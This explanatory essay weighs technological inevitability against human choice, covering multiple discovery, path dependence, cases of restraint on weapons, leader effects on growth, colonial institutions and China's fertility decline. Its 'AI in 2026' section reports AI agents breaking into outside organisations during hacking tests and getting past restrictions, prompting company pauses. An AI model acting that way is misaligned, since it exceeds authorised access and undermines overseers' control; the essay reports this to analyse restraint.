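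Merton's condition that researchers must focus on a problem leaves room for people to steer technology. Researchers focus on a problem partly because they, governments or buyers care about it. If people had wanted something else, the same knowledge and tools might have sat unused. So even if few inventions depend on one inventor, as Merton's hypothesis implies, they may still depend on what people want.

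How alike the multiples were is also unclear. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics pilloried the 1922 list for being so imprecise about what counts as the same idea. Its entry for the steamboat names five claimants. One of them, James Rumsey, drove his boat by pumping a jet of water out of the stern, while Robert Fulton used paddle wheels. Both men invented the steamboat if any boat that moves by steam counts, but a shipyard limited to Rumsey's version would have had a much worse boat. Versions of the integrated circuit also differed. Jack Kilby joined the parts of his with fine wires, while Robert Noyce printed the connections onto the chip, which made mass production practical.

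Such lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out the inventions that nobody duplicated. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looks for studies that start from a whole population of ideas instead.

| Evidence | Share that more than one person or team found |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | about 2.5% of projects |
| Structures of proteins, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Lasting new terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | at most 5.6% |
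| US patents | about 0.02% |

The patent figure comes from 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications. It is low partly because inventors who are beaten to an invention often don't apply for a patent. Clancy infers the survey figure by doubling the 1.2% of scientists who said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, because they were on average about halfway through their projects.

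If an idea has a 3% chance each year of occurring to someone else, the chance that nobody has it within twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. With a 10% chance each year, it is only 12%. Clancy thinks important ideas may be closer to the second case, though he chose 10% as an illustration, not an estimate. Data on proteins support him. Research teams can guess in advance which proteins will matter, and more teams work on those. Papers on structures that several teams solved received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for structures that one team solved. He compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow back if cut down, though many of its branches and twigs would not.

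Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* reports that separate teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. This is more plausible given that an important technology attracts many inventors, and a description as broad as "the telephone" can fit what several of them make. Lemley adds that the real exceptions often came from accidents. Clancy worries most about ideas that look unpromising at first but turn out to matter, because hardly anyone is working on them.

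Wars have separated scientists for long enough to show how research develops in isolated groups. After 1914, researchers in the Allied countries and the Central Powers mostly stopped reading each other's work, and citations of enemy work fell by 85%. The titles of their papers show that their topics grew further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had much less contact than usual. When it ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on such problems. But American mathematics as a whole did not obviously improve when Soviet results arrived, perhaps because Americans already had the most important ones.

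### What the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common

*Progression of the Inevitable* points out that proving a technology inevitable would require rerunning history and getting the same result. Civilisations that developed in isolation are the closest substitute for a rerun. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, according to Barnett and colleagues, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, money, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues think there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and compare such cases to the eyes of humans and octopuses, which evolved separately but both work like a camera.

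Drago objects that the wheel was missing. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but moved goods on porters' backs, even along wide, paved Maya roads. Historians usually explain this by the lack of horses and oxen. Drago answers that people could have used handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that llamas in Peru can pull a cart. Llama carts may have been impractical, though, because Inca roads climbed steep mountains on flights of steps. The wheelbarrow is a stronger example than he suggests. Chinese workers were using wheelbarrows by about the second century CE. Europeans had carts and good reason to want wheelbarrows too, but as far as anyone knows, they didn't use them for another thousand years.

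The order of inventions differed too. Smiths in Mesopotamia worked copper long before anyone there built a city, but the people of Teotihuacan built theirs with stone tools. The Incas ran an empire of perhaps ten million people without writing, and kept their accounts on knotted cords. So "roughly the same order" is too strong, unless "roughly" allows for a gap of several thousand years. A gap like that also decided who conquered whom. If the Aztecs rather than the Spanish had had guns, steel and ocean-going ships, both civilisations might still have industrialised, but the people of Mexico would not have done so as Spain's subjects.

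The comparison, like the cases of farming villages and states, supports the claim that some broad solutions recur. It offers much less evidence about when they appear or which version people get.

The toys also show that people can know of an invention for centuries without using it. Ridley, a science writer, gives an opposite case, the wheeled suitcase, which the American luggage maker Bernard Sadow did not try to patent until 1970, the year after people first landed on the moon. Nobody had refused the idea, but travellers had porters, and they gained a reason to want wheels only as more people flew and porters grew scarce.

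Even if a technology's invention is inevitable, its use may not be, because others still have to pay for it, permit it and learn to operate it. Most countries invent very little, so for them the only question is whether they will adopt what is invented elsewhere. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad cite estimates that foreign technology accounts for around 90% or more of the productivity growth that most countries get from technology.

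### Does rivalry between states speed adoption?

Dafoe's theory that war and trade push states towards similar technology implies that a country should adopt new technology faster when it has more to fear from others. Milner and Solstad test a version of this. In their model, a government depends on the support of firms that stand to lose from a new technology and consumers who stand to gain. It may also get into a dispute with another country. When a few countries hold most of the world's power, one more railway line rarely decides who wins, so the government can please the threatened firms with little risk. When countries are closely matched, the same railway line is more likely to decide the outcome. Even the firms then have some reason to accept it, since they too would suffer from a defeat.

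Milner and Solstad measured how concentrated power was with an index based on each state's share of the world's people, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. They compared it with the spread of twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. On average, use of a new technology per person grew by 4.26% a year. When concentration was one standard deviation below average, the expected rate was 5.6%, about 31% faster. The link became about 20% stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which have little military use.

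The analysis covers more than 80,000 combinations of country, technology and year, but this greatly overstates the independent evidence. There is only one international system, and its concentration rose and fell just a handful of times in 188 years. Some other factor that changed at the same times could explain the result. Milner and Solstad did a lot to rule this out. The result held when they allowed for the years just after the world wars, and when they dropped iron, steel and energy from the index because these are themselves signs of technology. Changes in concentration also came before changes in adoption, not the other way round.

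Milner and Solstad illustrate the mechanism with Sweden, where parliament refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways. Big landowners feared that industry would weaken them politically, and some opponents said that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament soon agreed to pay, after the politician Johan August Gripenstedt had compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of the government's revenue. Everyone had known for years that trains could carry troops, but the danger was new. However, the index had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by their estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. A war between Sweden's neighbours probably frightened Swedish politicians much more than the worldwide distribution of power did.

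Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and invention for the twenty technologies they studied. This fits the distinction between inventing a technology and using it, and suggests that the pressure to adopt varies from one period to another, whereas the comparison to a stream running down a valley implies constant pressure. They mention that during the Cold War, when power was highly concentrated, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop nuclear technology from spreading.

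### The keyboard dispute

Even a technology that arrives everywhere can owe its form to an accident, as railways owe their gauge to English colliery wagons. Ogburn and Thomas list three claimants to the invention of the typewriter, so somebody would surely have built one, but its keys might have been arranged differently.

The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of path dependence in "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985). On his account, the makers of an early typewriter in the 1870s rearranged the letters to keep the metal type bars from jamming. Typists then learned to type by touch on that layout. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that offices had, so both had a reason to keep it. Later machines no longer jammed, but by then switching would have cost too much for any one typist or office. August Dvorak patented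 a rival layout in 1936. David cited a wartime US Navy study in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) that Dvorak's keyboard was probably no real improvement on the ordinary one. The Navy's study had no proper comparison group, and Dvorak was serving in the Navy as an efficiency expert. A more careful government test in 1956 found that typists who switched needed about a month to regain their old speed, and that typists who spent a similar time practising on the ordinary keyboard improved more. Other research gave Dvorak's layout an advantage of a few per cent at most. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that if switching had paid for itself in ten days, some employer would have done it.

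They seem to be right about the keyboard. David had called QWERTY the wrong system, and the evidence for that is poor. But he later insisted that path dependence needn't lead to a bad outcome, and the keyboard is still an example of path dependence, since hardly anyone designing one from scratch would put the letters in that order. The dispute suggests that accidents matter most where the alternatives are about equally good. When one is far better, somebody has an incentive to pay for the switch.

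Path dependence matters mainly because people often can't find out which alternative is better, since only the one they chose gets developed. The economist Robin Cowan gave nuclear reactors as an example in 1990. The US Navy picked a reactor cooled by ordinary water because it suited submarines. The companies that built it then sold larger versions to power stations, and most of the world's power reactors still descend from that design. Some engineers thought gas-cooled reactors would have been safer or cheaper on land, but nobody has spent enough on them to know.

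*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described technodeterminist, applies the same reasoning to politics. Britain was eventually going to lose its empire, because it was too small and the empire cost too much. But Americans left through a war, Canadians and Australians through a long series of peaceful steps, and Indians through a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. The fact that all four countries became independent leaves out most of what mattered to the people who lived through it. The reply also mentions the Amish, who for generations have chosen which technologies to use. They can do this because a powerful state protects them, so their example doesn't show that a state could do the same.

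### Five cases of restraint

Barnett and colleagues admit that governments can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, which a country can replace with coal. They think the real test is a technology that does something nothing else can do, and they list three failures. Britain banned the export of industrial machines in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but gave up within about five years. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press, but Protestantism grew anyway.

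The last case is less clear than they suggest. Protestantism did not grow much in Spain or Italy, where censors and the Inquisition were strictest. Censorship may have had little to do with that, but the monarchs who tried hardest got what they wanted. We also can't judge how often restraint fails from three failures picked to illustrate a thesis.

Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of making their claim impossible to refute, because they can say that any technology people develop had a decisive advantage and any technology people don't develop lacked one. Critics make the same complaint about explanations by selection, and the answer in both cases is to judge the advantage by what well-informed people expected beforehand. The five cases below are well-known attempts at restraint.

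| Case | Advantage given up | Who coordinated | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Small while the country was at peace and isolated | One government | About 250 years, never completely |
| Biological weapons | Small for states with nuclear weapons | The US alone in 1969, then a treaty in 1972 | Half a century, with one enormous violation |
| Human cloning | Small and slow to arrive | National laws and scientists' own norms | About 30 years |
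| Civilian nuclear power | Moderate, since other fuels exist | Separate governments and voters | Decades in some countries, with reversals |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | The US and the Soviet Union, then a treaty in 1968 | Over 50 years for most states, while nine have the weapons |

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. After winning the civil wars, the Tokugawa family began licensing gunmaking in the early 1600s and gradually ordered fewer guns. Noel Perrin told this story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) as proof that a society can give up a weapon. Other historians have objected that the Japanese never gave guns up. Lords kept them in their armouries, and villagers used them to scare animals off the crops. Demand for better guns mostly disappeared because the fighting had ended. The policy also kept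 potential rebels from arming, so it did the shoguns little harm until 1853, when American warships arrived and Japan had nothing to match them.

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons, and that American research might show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors to detect this. The two governments disagreed about how useful the same weapons were. A technology's advantage is partly a matter of judgment, so restraint depends partly on persuading the other side that it has little to gain.

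Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, though scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Barnett and colleagues call this a genuine but weak counterexample, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage. They are right, and the case is even weaker than they suggest. Researchers didn't manage to clone a monkey by the method used on the sheep until about 2017, so for most of that time scientists might not have been able to clone a human even if they had tried.

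American power companies ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Neither Germany nor the United States was conquered or ruined as a result, which fits the rule about substitutes. Drago, however, takes energy as evidence for his side. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades, while they were still too expensive to compete, because people worried about the climate. Renewable sources now produce closer to a third of all electricity than the nearly half Drago claims, which is closer to their share of generating capacity. But he is right that somebody had to pay for the early solar panels, and that the people who did so had a goal. Solar power might have become cheap anyway some decades later, but the delay would have mattered because carbon dioxide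 stays in the air for centuries.

Nuclear weapons are the most important case because the advantage they give is clearly large. Barnett and colleagues write that many countries developed them, but only nine of nearly two hundred have them today. In 1963 John F. Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all began work towards a bomb and stopped, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. The superpowers brought about much of this by offering some allies protection, threatening to withdraw it from others, and letting inspectors into reactors. Even so, most of the states that gave up the bomb had a stronger ally that would defend them, and the strongest states kept theirs.

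No great power in these cases knowingly gave up, for long, a weapon that it thought would decide a contest with its rivals. That supports a modest version of what Barnett and colleagues believe, but not their statement that forgoing such a technology entirely seems to be beyond us. Most governments have forgone nuclear weapons, the most powerful weapons there are. Five famous cases can't settle much, and the sample has a bias that is hard to correct, because historians have little to write about when people refuse a technology so early that nobody finds out what it could do.

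### AI in 2026

By Barnett and colleagues' standard, AI should be the hardest technology to restrain, because it could raise output in almost every kind of work. Yet two of its leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped parts of their work several times during 2026.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors and may not make anyone safer. Similar reasoning keeps two states armed when both would rather be unarmed.

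In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

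In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one step that didn't need anyone else's agreement, and OpenAI promised to match it. Later that month, after more incidents in which its agents got past restrictions, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report of 28 September,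 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

Governments have agreed on less. After a summit in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. On 29 September President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

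Most of these decisions only delay the technology, and Barnett and colleagues never denied that people can do that. Stopping training for two weeks to repair safeguards is what a careful aircraft maker does after a crash. The shelved release keeps the model from customers, but OpenAI can still use it internally. The September pause is harder to classify because it has a condition but no end date. It will have been a delay if the safeguards take a month, and restraint if they prove impossible and OpenAI still doesn't resume.

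A delay can still matter a great deal. If a dangerous ability will arrive in one year and a defence against it in two, delaying the ability by a year means that people have the defence when they need it. Drago makes a similar point when he says that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. People who delay a technology for this purpose are steering history, even if the technology eventually arrives. The summer's pauses were supposed to provide this kind of time, and it is too early to say whether the companies used it well.

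The earlier cases give mixed hints about whether anything stronger is likely. AI has no equivalent of the Tokugawa government, which could license every maker. The leading companies are also closely matched, which should make each quicker to adopt whatever the others have, if Milner and Solstad's finding about states applies to companies. Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, within days of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, though Google restricted access at first. On the other hand, most of the leading developers are in two countries, as most nuclear weapons were when Washington and Moscow agreed to stop others from getting them. But those two governments were keeping a technology from others, which is easier than giving it up themselves.

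A company would show restraint if it kept a model off the market while a rival was taking its customers with an equally capable one. So would the United States and China if they both gave up some kind of AI system that each wanted and could build, and allowed inspectors to check. By 7 October 2026, neither government had announced such a step.

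## Do leaders, institutions and policies change outcomes?

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Hubert Humphrey, whom he had narrowly beaten the year before, might have taken the same advice. Historians can read the memoranda and make a reasonable guess, but they can't test it, so Tolstoy's and Carlyle's followers could go on disagreeing about great men indefinitely. Economists have since looked for cases in which luck decided who was in charge or how people were governed.

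### Leaders who died in office

Comparing a country's economy before and after a change of leader can mislead, because voters and plotters tend to remove leaders when times are bad. If a slump brings down a government and the economy then recovers, as it would have done anyway, the new leader seems to have caused the recovery. A fatal heart attack or plane crash usually has no such connection with the economy. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore compiled a list of the national leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of these, 77 died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and 57 of those deaths had good enough growth data to be used.

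For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Some of the changes were large. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the rebels, and the economy grew by 2.4% a year.

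Across all 57 deaths, though, growth changed by only −0.1 percentage points on average, as expected if good leaders die about as often as bad ones. Jones and Olken therefore tested the size of the changes, whatever their direction. If leaders make no difference, growth should change no more around a leader's death than at other times in the same country. But the variance of the changes, a measure of their spread, was 31% higher than normal. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 6% of the time by one calculation and 2% by another.

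Jones and Olken estimated from the extra spread that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. If leaders' abilities follow a bell curve, about one in six is at least that good. After ten years, such a leader would leave the country about 16% richer than an average one. As a check, they pretended each leader had died five or six years earlier and found nothing unusual at those dates. The evidence is weaker when they also leave out the first two years after each death, because by the second method chance would then produce the result 17% of the time.

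The effect came from autocrats. The 29 deaths in autocracies imply that a leader one standard deviation above average adds 2.1 percentage points to annual growth, while growth changed no more than usual after the 22 deaths in democracies. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties, although that group includes only nine deaths. Parliaments and courts may stop elected leaders from doing much good or harm. It's also possible that elected leaders matter but their successors are usually too similar for this test to detect an effect.

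### Assassins who missed

On 8 November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off there. He had a train to catch because bad weather had kept him from flying back to Berlin. Assassins often strike in times of crisis, so comparing countries where they strike with countries where they don't would be misleading. But once an assassin has fired, whether the bullet kills is largely luck. Jones and Olken therefore compared successful assassinations with failed ones in *Hit or Miss?*, a 2007 working paper published in a journal in 2009.

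Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found reports of 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy soon afterwards if the assassin succeeded than if he failed. The estimated difference was 19 points after ten years but had mostly faded after twenty. The death of an elected leader did not change the form of government. Successful assassinations also had no detectable effect on whether a new war began.

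This comparison of successful and failed attempts can't show whether killing an autocrat helps democracy or failing to kill him harms it, for example because he then arrests his opponents. Jones and Olken think the main reason is that killing him helps, but their evidence for this is weaker because it comes from comparing years with attempts to years without them. About three-quarters of attempts fail, and failures seem to make democracy slightly less likely. So attempts on autocrats' lives do little for democracy on average, even though the result of a particular attempt may matter a great deal.

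Even when an assassination changes history, the result may not be what the assassins wanted. The revolutionaries who killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881 hoped to bring down the autocracy. On the morning of his death, he had approved a modest plan to consult elected representatives. His son dropped the plan and ruled more harshly, so the killing probably did change Russian history.

### Giving credit to a particular leader

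Leaders could differ a great deal in ability without anyone knowing which ones are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. They subtract growth in the rest of the region that year from each country's growth, then divide the remainder into the leader's contribution, lasting differences between countries, and luck. The standard deviation of leaders' contributions is 1.33 percentage points, close to what Jones and Olken found, but luck moves growth up or down by about 4.6 points from one year to the next.

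Suppose a president serves for six years, and her country grows 3 points a year faster than its neighbours. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the luck in a six-year average is typically 4.6/√6, or about 1.9 points. That is still more than the typical difference between leaders. Ignoring lasting differences between countries, which make the problem harder, her likely share of the 3 points is:

1.33² / (1.33² + 1.9²) ≈ 0.33

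The best guess is therefore that she added 1 point a year. Her true contribution could plausibly be anything from −1.1 to 3.1 points, so she may have held the country back. We could be reasonably sure that she helped only if her country outgrew its neighbours by more than 6 points a year.

Most leaders are in her position. Of the 646 who served at least three years and had complete data, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish only 44 from an average leader. Seretse Khama, under whom Botswana's income per person grew by almost 10% a year, ranks first. Deng Xiaoping isn't among the 44, because China's growth fluctuated a lot and was also high under most of its other leaders. Easterly and Pennings also used simulations to test how well average growth in office measures a leader's contribution. It was off by 3.2 percentage points on average, whereas assuming that all leaders were equally good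 was off by only 1.5.

Even these 44 may not deserve the credit or blame. Raoul Cédras of Haiti ranks last largely because other countries imposed trade sanctions after his coup. Nixon and Dwight Eisenhower do badly partly because Europe was growing fast at the time. Four of the prime ministers who governed Japan between 1952 and 1972 are among the best. All four may have been exceptional leaders, but they may simply have governed during the same long boom.

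### Shuffling the leaders

In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) use a test designed to avoid mistaking long booms for the effects of leaders. They measure how much of the variation in growth they can account for knowing only who was in power each year. Then they shuffle the order of a country's leaders, keeping the length of each term the same, and measure it again. The shuffled terms can still fit the data well, because almost any way of dividing history into periods will separate some booms from some slumps. When they shuffled American mayors, the terms appeared to account for 61% of the variation in local employment, and the real order accounted for no more than that.

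The actual order in which national leaders served between 1876 and 2010 accounted for 27.5% of the variation in economic growth, while randomly shuffled orders accounted for 24.4% on average. Only three of 1,000 shuffles accounted for at least as much as the actual order. So leaders do seem to matter, though most of their apparent influence would show up even if they had served in random order.

Berry and Fowler conclude that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. These figures are inconsistent if "variation" means variance (the square of the standard deviation), as it usually does. The standard deviation of growth in their data is 6 points, so if leaders produced 24% of the variance, a leader one standard deviation above average would add about 2.9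 points. An effect of 1.5 points implies that leaders produce only about 6% of the variance. The 1.5-point figure agrees with the other two studies, so 6% is probably closer to the truth.

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from their addressing different questions. Jones and Olken and Berry and Fowler ask whether leaders differ at all, while Easterly and Pennings ask which leaders were good. The same data can answer the first question without answering the second, just as someone who tosses each of a thousand slightly bent coins twenty times can show that the coins differ but can't say with confidence which ones favor heads.

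The studies disagree about democracies. Berry and Fowler found no sign of leader effects in the 35 countries that were democracies throughout, which fits what Jones and Olken found. Easterly and Pennings estimate that leader effects have a standard deviation of 1.04 points in established democracies and 1.35 elsewhere, and can't rule out that the two are equal. Their method treats each year's luck as independent of the last, so it tends to credit a prime minister for a five-year boom during his term. Berry and Fowler's shuffling avoids this error, but it can miss modest effects and provides little information where every leader serves for the same length of time.

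These tests can show that a leader changed outcomes, but not that he intended the change. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards, according to Jones and Olken, so he probably made an enormous difference. But in 1958 he set out to overtake Britain's industry within about fifteen years, and the campaign led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

The tests also cover short periods. Jones and Olken's five-year comparisons can't show whether a country with a bad leader later catches up. Smith and Gray (2021) adapted the shuffling test to long premodern records in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*. But no such test could show whether different chiefs would have kept people from taking up farming, because nobody knows who the chiefs were.

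### The division of Korea

Differences between leaders add up slowly. A leader who adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth makes a country about 9% richer after six years, and the next leader may well undo it. If two otherwise identical countries each had thirteen leaders in a row, serving six years apiece, one country would typically be about 1.6 times as rich as the other after those 78 years. South Korea's income per person is about thirty times North Korea's, according to estimates by the South's central bank, and a gap that large needs a cause that lasts longer than most leaders do.

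Economists often regard Korea as a natural experiment in institutions, the rules on matters such as who may own property and who may govern. In August 1945 two American officers spent about half an hour with a National Geographic map choosing a line between the American and Soviet occupation zones. They picked the 38th parallel, largely because it left Seoul on the American side. Koreans on both sides of the line spoke the same language and had lived under the same Japanese colonial government, and the North had more of the heavy industry. The North then adopted central planning, while the South kept private firms and sold its goods abroad.

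This makes it very hard to blame the gap between North and South Korea on climate, ancestry or ancient culture. It doesn't show which institutions mattered, because the two states differed in many ways at once, including their allies, trading partners and the share of income they spent on the army. Democracy can't explain the South's early success, because the South grew fast under two military rulers, Park Chung Hee and Chun Doo Hwan, who both appear among Easterly and Pennings's best leaders. The North has had only three leaders, all from the Kim family, so perhaps a planned economy under someone else would have done less badly. The North was at least as rich as the South well into the 1960s, so an economist studying Korea then might have concluded that planning worked better.

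The division of Korea had enormous effects that nobody planned. The American officers who drew the dividing line in 1945 wanted to settle where Japanese troops would surrender, and both Korean governments wanted to rule the whole country.

### Colonies that changed places

In "Reversal of Fortune" (2002), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson compared places that Europeans colonised. In 1500, Mexico, Peru and India had large cities, while what are now Canada and Australia had hardly any towns. Today Canada and Australia are richer than the other three. In a sample of 41 former colonies, countries where the share of people living in towns was 10 percentage points lower in 1500 had, on average, about twice the income per person in 1995. A country's soil and climate have changed little since 1500, so they can't easily explain why rich places became poor.

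Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argue that Europeans took over systems of tribute and forced labour where many people already lived. Where few people lived, Europeans settled in large numbers and demanded secure property and a say in government for themselves. This difference mattered most once industry arrived in the nineteenth century, because people with secure property had more reason to invest in industry.

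But in 2004 Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued that settlers also brought education and skills, which might explain the growth just as well as institutions. Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman showed in 2014 that the reversal disappears if one follows people instead of places. The descendants of populations that were advanced in 1500 still tend to be richer, wherever they live now. That could be because of their skills, or because they made rules that favoured them.

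Even if institutions made the difference, the colonisers may not have been very free to choose them. The founders of Virginia hoped to find gold and live off Indian labour, much as the Spanish did in Peru. They failed at both, and within about a decade the company that ran the colony was offering settlers land and an elected assembly. Institutions can therefore change a country's future even when they were themselves shaped by circumstances, such as the size of the population before colonisation.

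From 1573 to 1812, Spain made more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, a system called the mita. Melissa Dell (2010) compared Peruvian districts just inside the mita's boundary with districts just outside it, along a stretch where the land is similar on both sides. Households inside the boundary now consume about 25% less, and their children are about 6 percentage points more likely to have stunted growth.

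Dell argues that Spain limited large private estates inside the boundary because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, estate owners had the influence to get roads built, and farmers can still use those roads to reach markets. If she is right, a system that Spain set up to extract silver made its subjects' descendants poorer two centuries after Spain abolished it. Her estimates for consumption are uncertain, though, and the one that allows most freely for gradual changes across the map is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

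### When neighbouring places look alike

Neighbouring places tend to be alike, but studies like these assume that each district or country adds new evidence. If one district is poor, the next probably is too, so a hundred districts may provide only as much evidence as ten independent observations. If a historical cause also covers a few large areas, those areas will sometimes coincide with present-day poverty by chance.

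In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly used a computer to generate pairs of unrelated random patterns in which nearby points resembled each other. The usual statistical tests often reported a strong connection between the two patterns, and their estimates of the probability of getting such a connection by chance were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

For *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly then examined 25 studies from leading journals on historical persistence, the claim that events long ago still shape the places where they happened. In 14 of them, chance would supposedly produce the main result less than once in a thousand times. When he adjusted for gradual change across the map in three basic ways, the effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. His slides on the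 project list the mita among the claims at issue, along with the idea that European settlers' death rates shaped colonial institutions.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, use a placebo test. They replace the historical cause with similarly patchy artificial patterns and check whether these predict the modern outcome just as well. If a map of past forced labour predicts poverty no better than most of the artificial maps do, it gives little reason to think that forced labour caused the poverty. When Kelly used a test of this kind on twenty studies in 2021, few of the historical causes predicted the outcome much better than the artificial patterns did.

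An event may have had a lasting effect even if it fails the test, and an effect that falls by half can still be large. Dell's comparison of neighbouring districts is also less exposed to the problem than a comparison across a whole continent. But there was only one mita boundary, and a line drawn at random through the Andes would sometimes separate richer villages from poorer ones too. The Korean evidence doesn't depend on such statistics, since nothing in the landscape could produce a thirtyfold income difference at the 38th parallel. There is therefore strong evidence that institutions can matter for decades, but the evidence that they matter for centuries after they end is much weaker than it looked in 2010.

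### China's falling birth rate

Around 1980 the Chinese government began limiting most urban couples, and many rural ones, to one child. It later said that its birth planning had prevented 400 million births. But the average number of children per woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to about 2.7 in 1980. By 2000 it was about 1.6, so roughly three-quarters of the decline since 1970 happened before the one-child policy could have had much effect.

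Policy was still important. In the early 1970s the government started a campaign called "Later, Longer, Fewer", which told couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Local officials kept records of women's births and contraception, and pressed women to have IUDs fitted and sometimes to have abortions. Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the campaign reduced births by 0.9 per woman, or 28% of China's modern fertility decline. Yi Chen and Yingfei Huang compared provinces that set up birth-planning offices in different years, and attributed about half of the fall during the 1970s to the campaign.

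Other countries help show what might have happened without compulsion. The figures below are approximate births per woman, based on UN estimates.

| | Government policy | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong pressure, then legal limits | 6.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Thailand | Voluntary family planning | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| South Korea | Voluntary, with incentives | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
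| Brazil | No national programme to reduce births | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

China's birth rate fell by 55% in the 1970s, much faster than in the three other countries compared. From 1980 to 2000, under the one-child policy, it fell by 41%, more slowly than in the other three, partly because it was already lower. Still, Thailand reached the same level by 2000 without limiting how many children people could have.

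All four countries were becoming healthier, more urban and better educated, and parents who expect their children to survive usually have fewer of them. Development probably explains a good part of China's fertility decline too. It explains the speed of the decline in the 1970s less convincingly, because China was then much poorer than Brazil or Thailand. But China had unusually low child mortality for such a poor country, so income alone understates its development.

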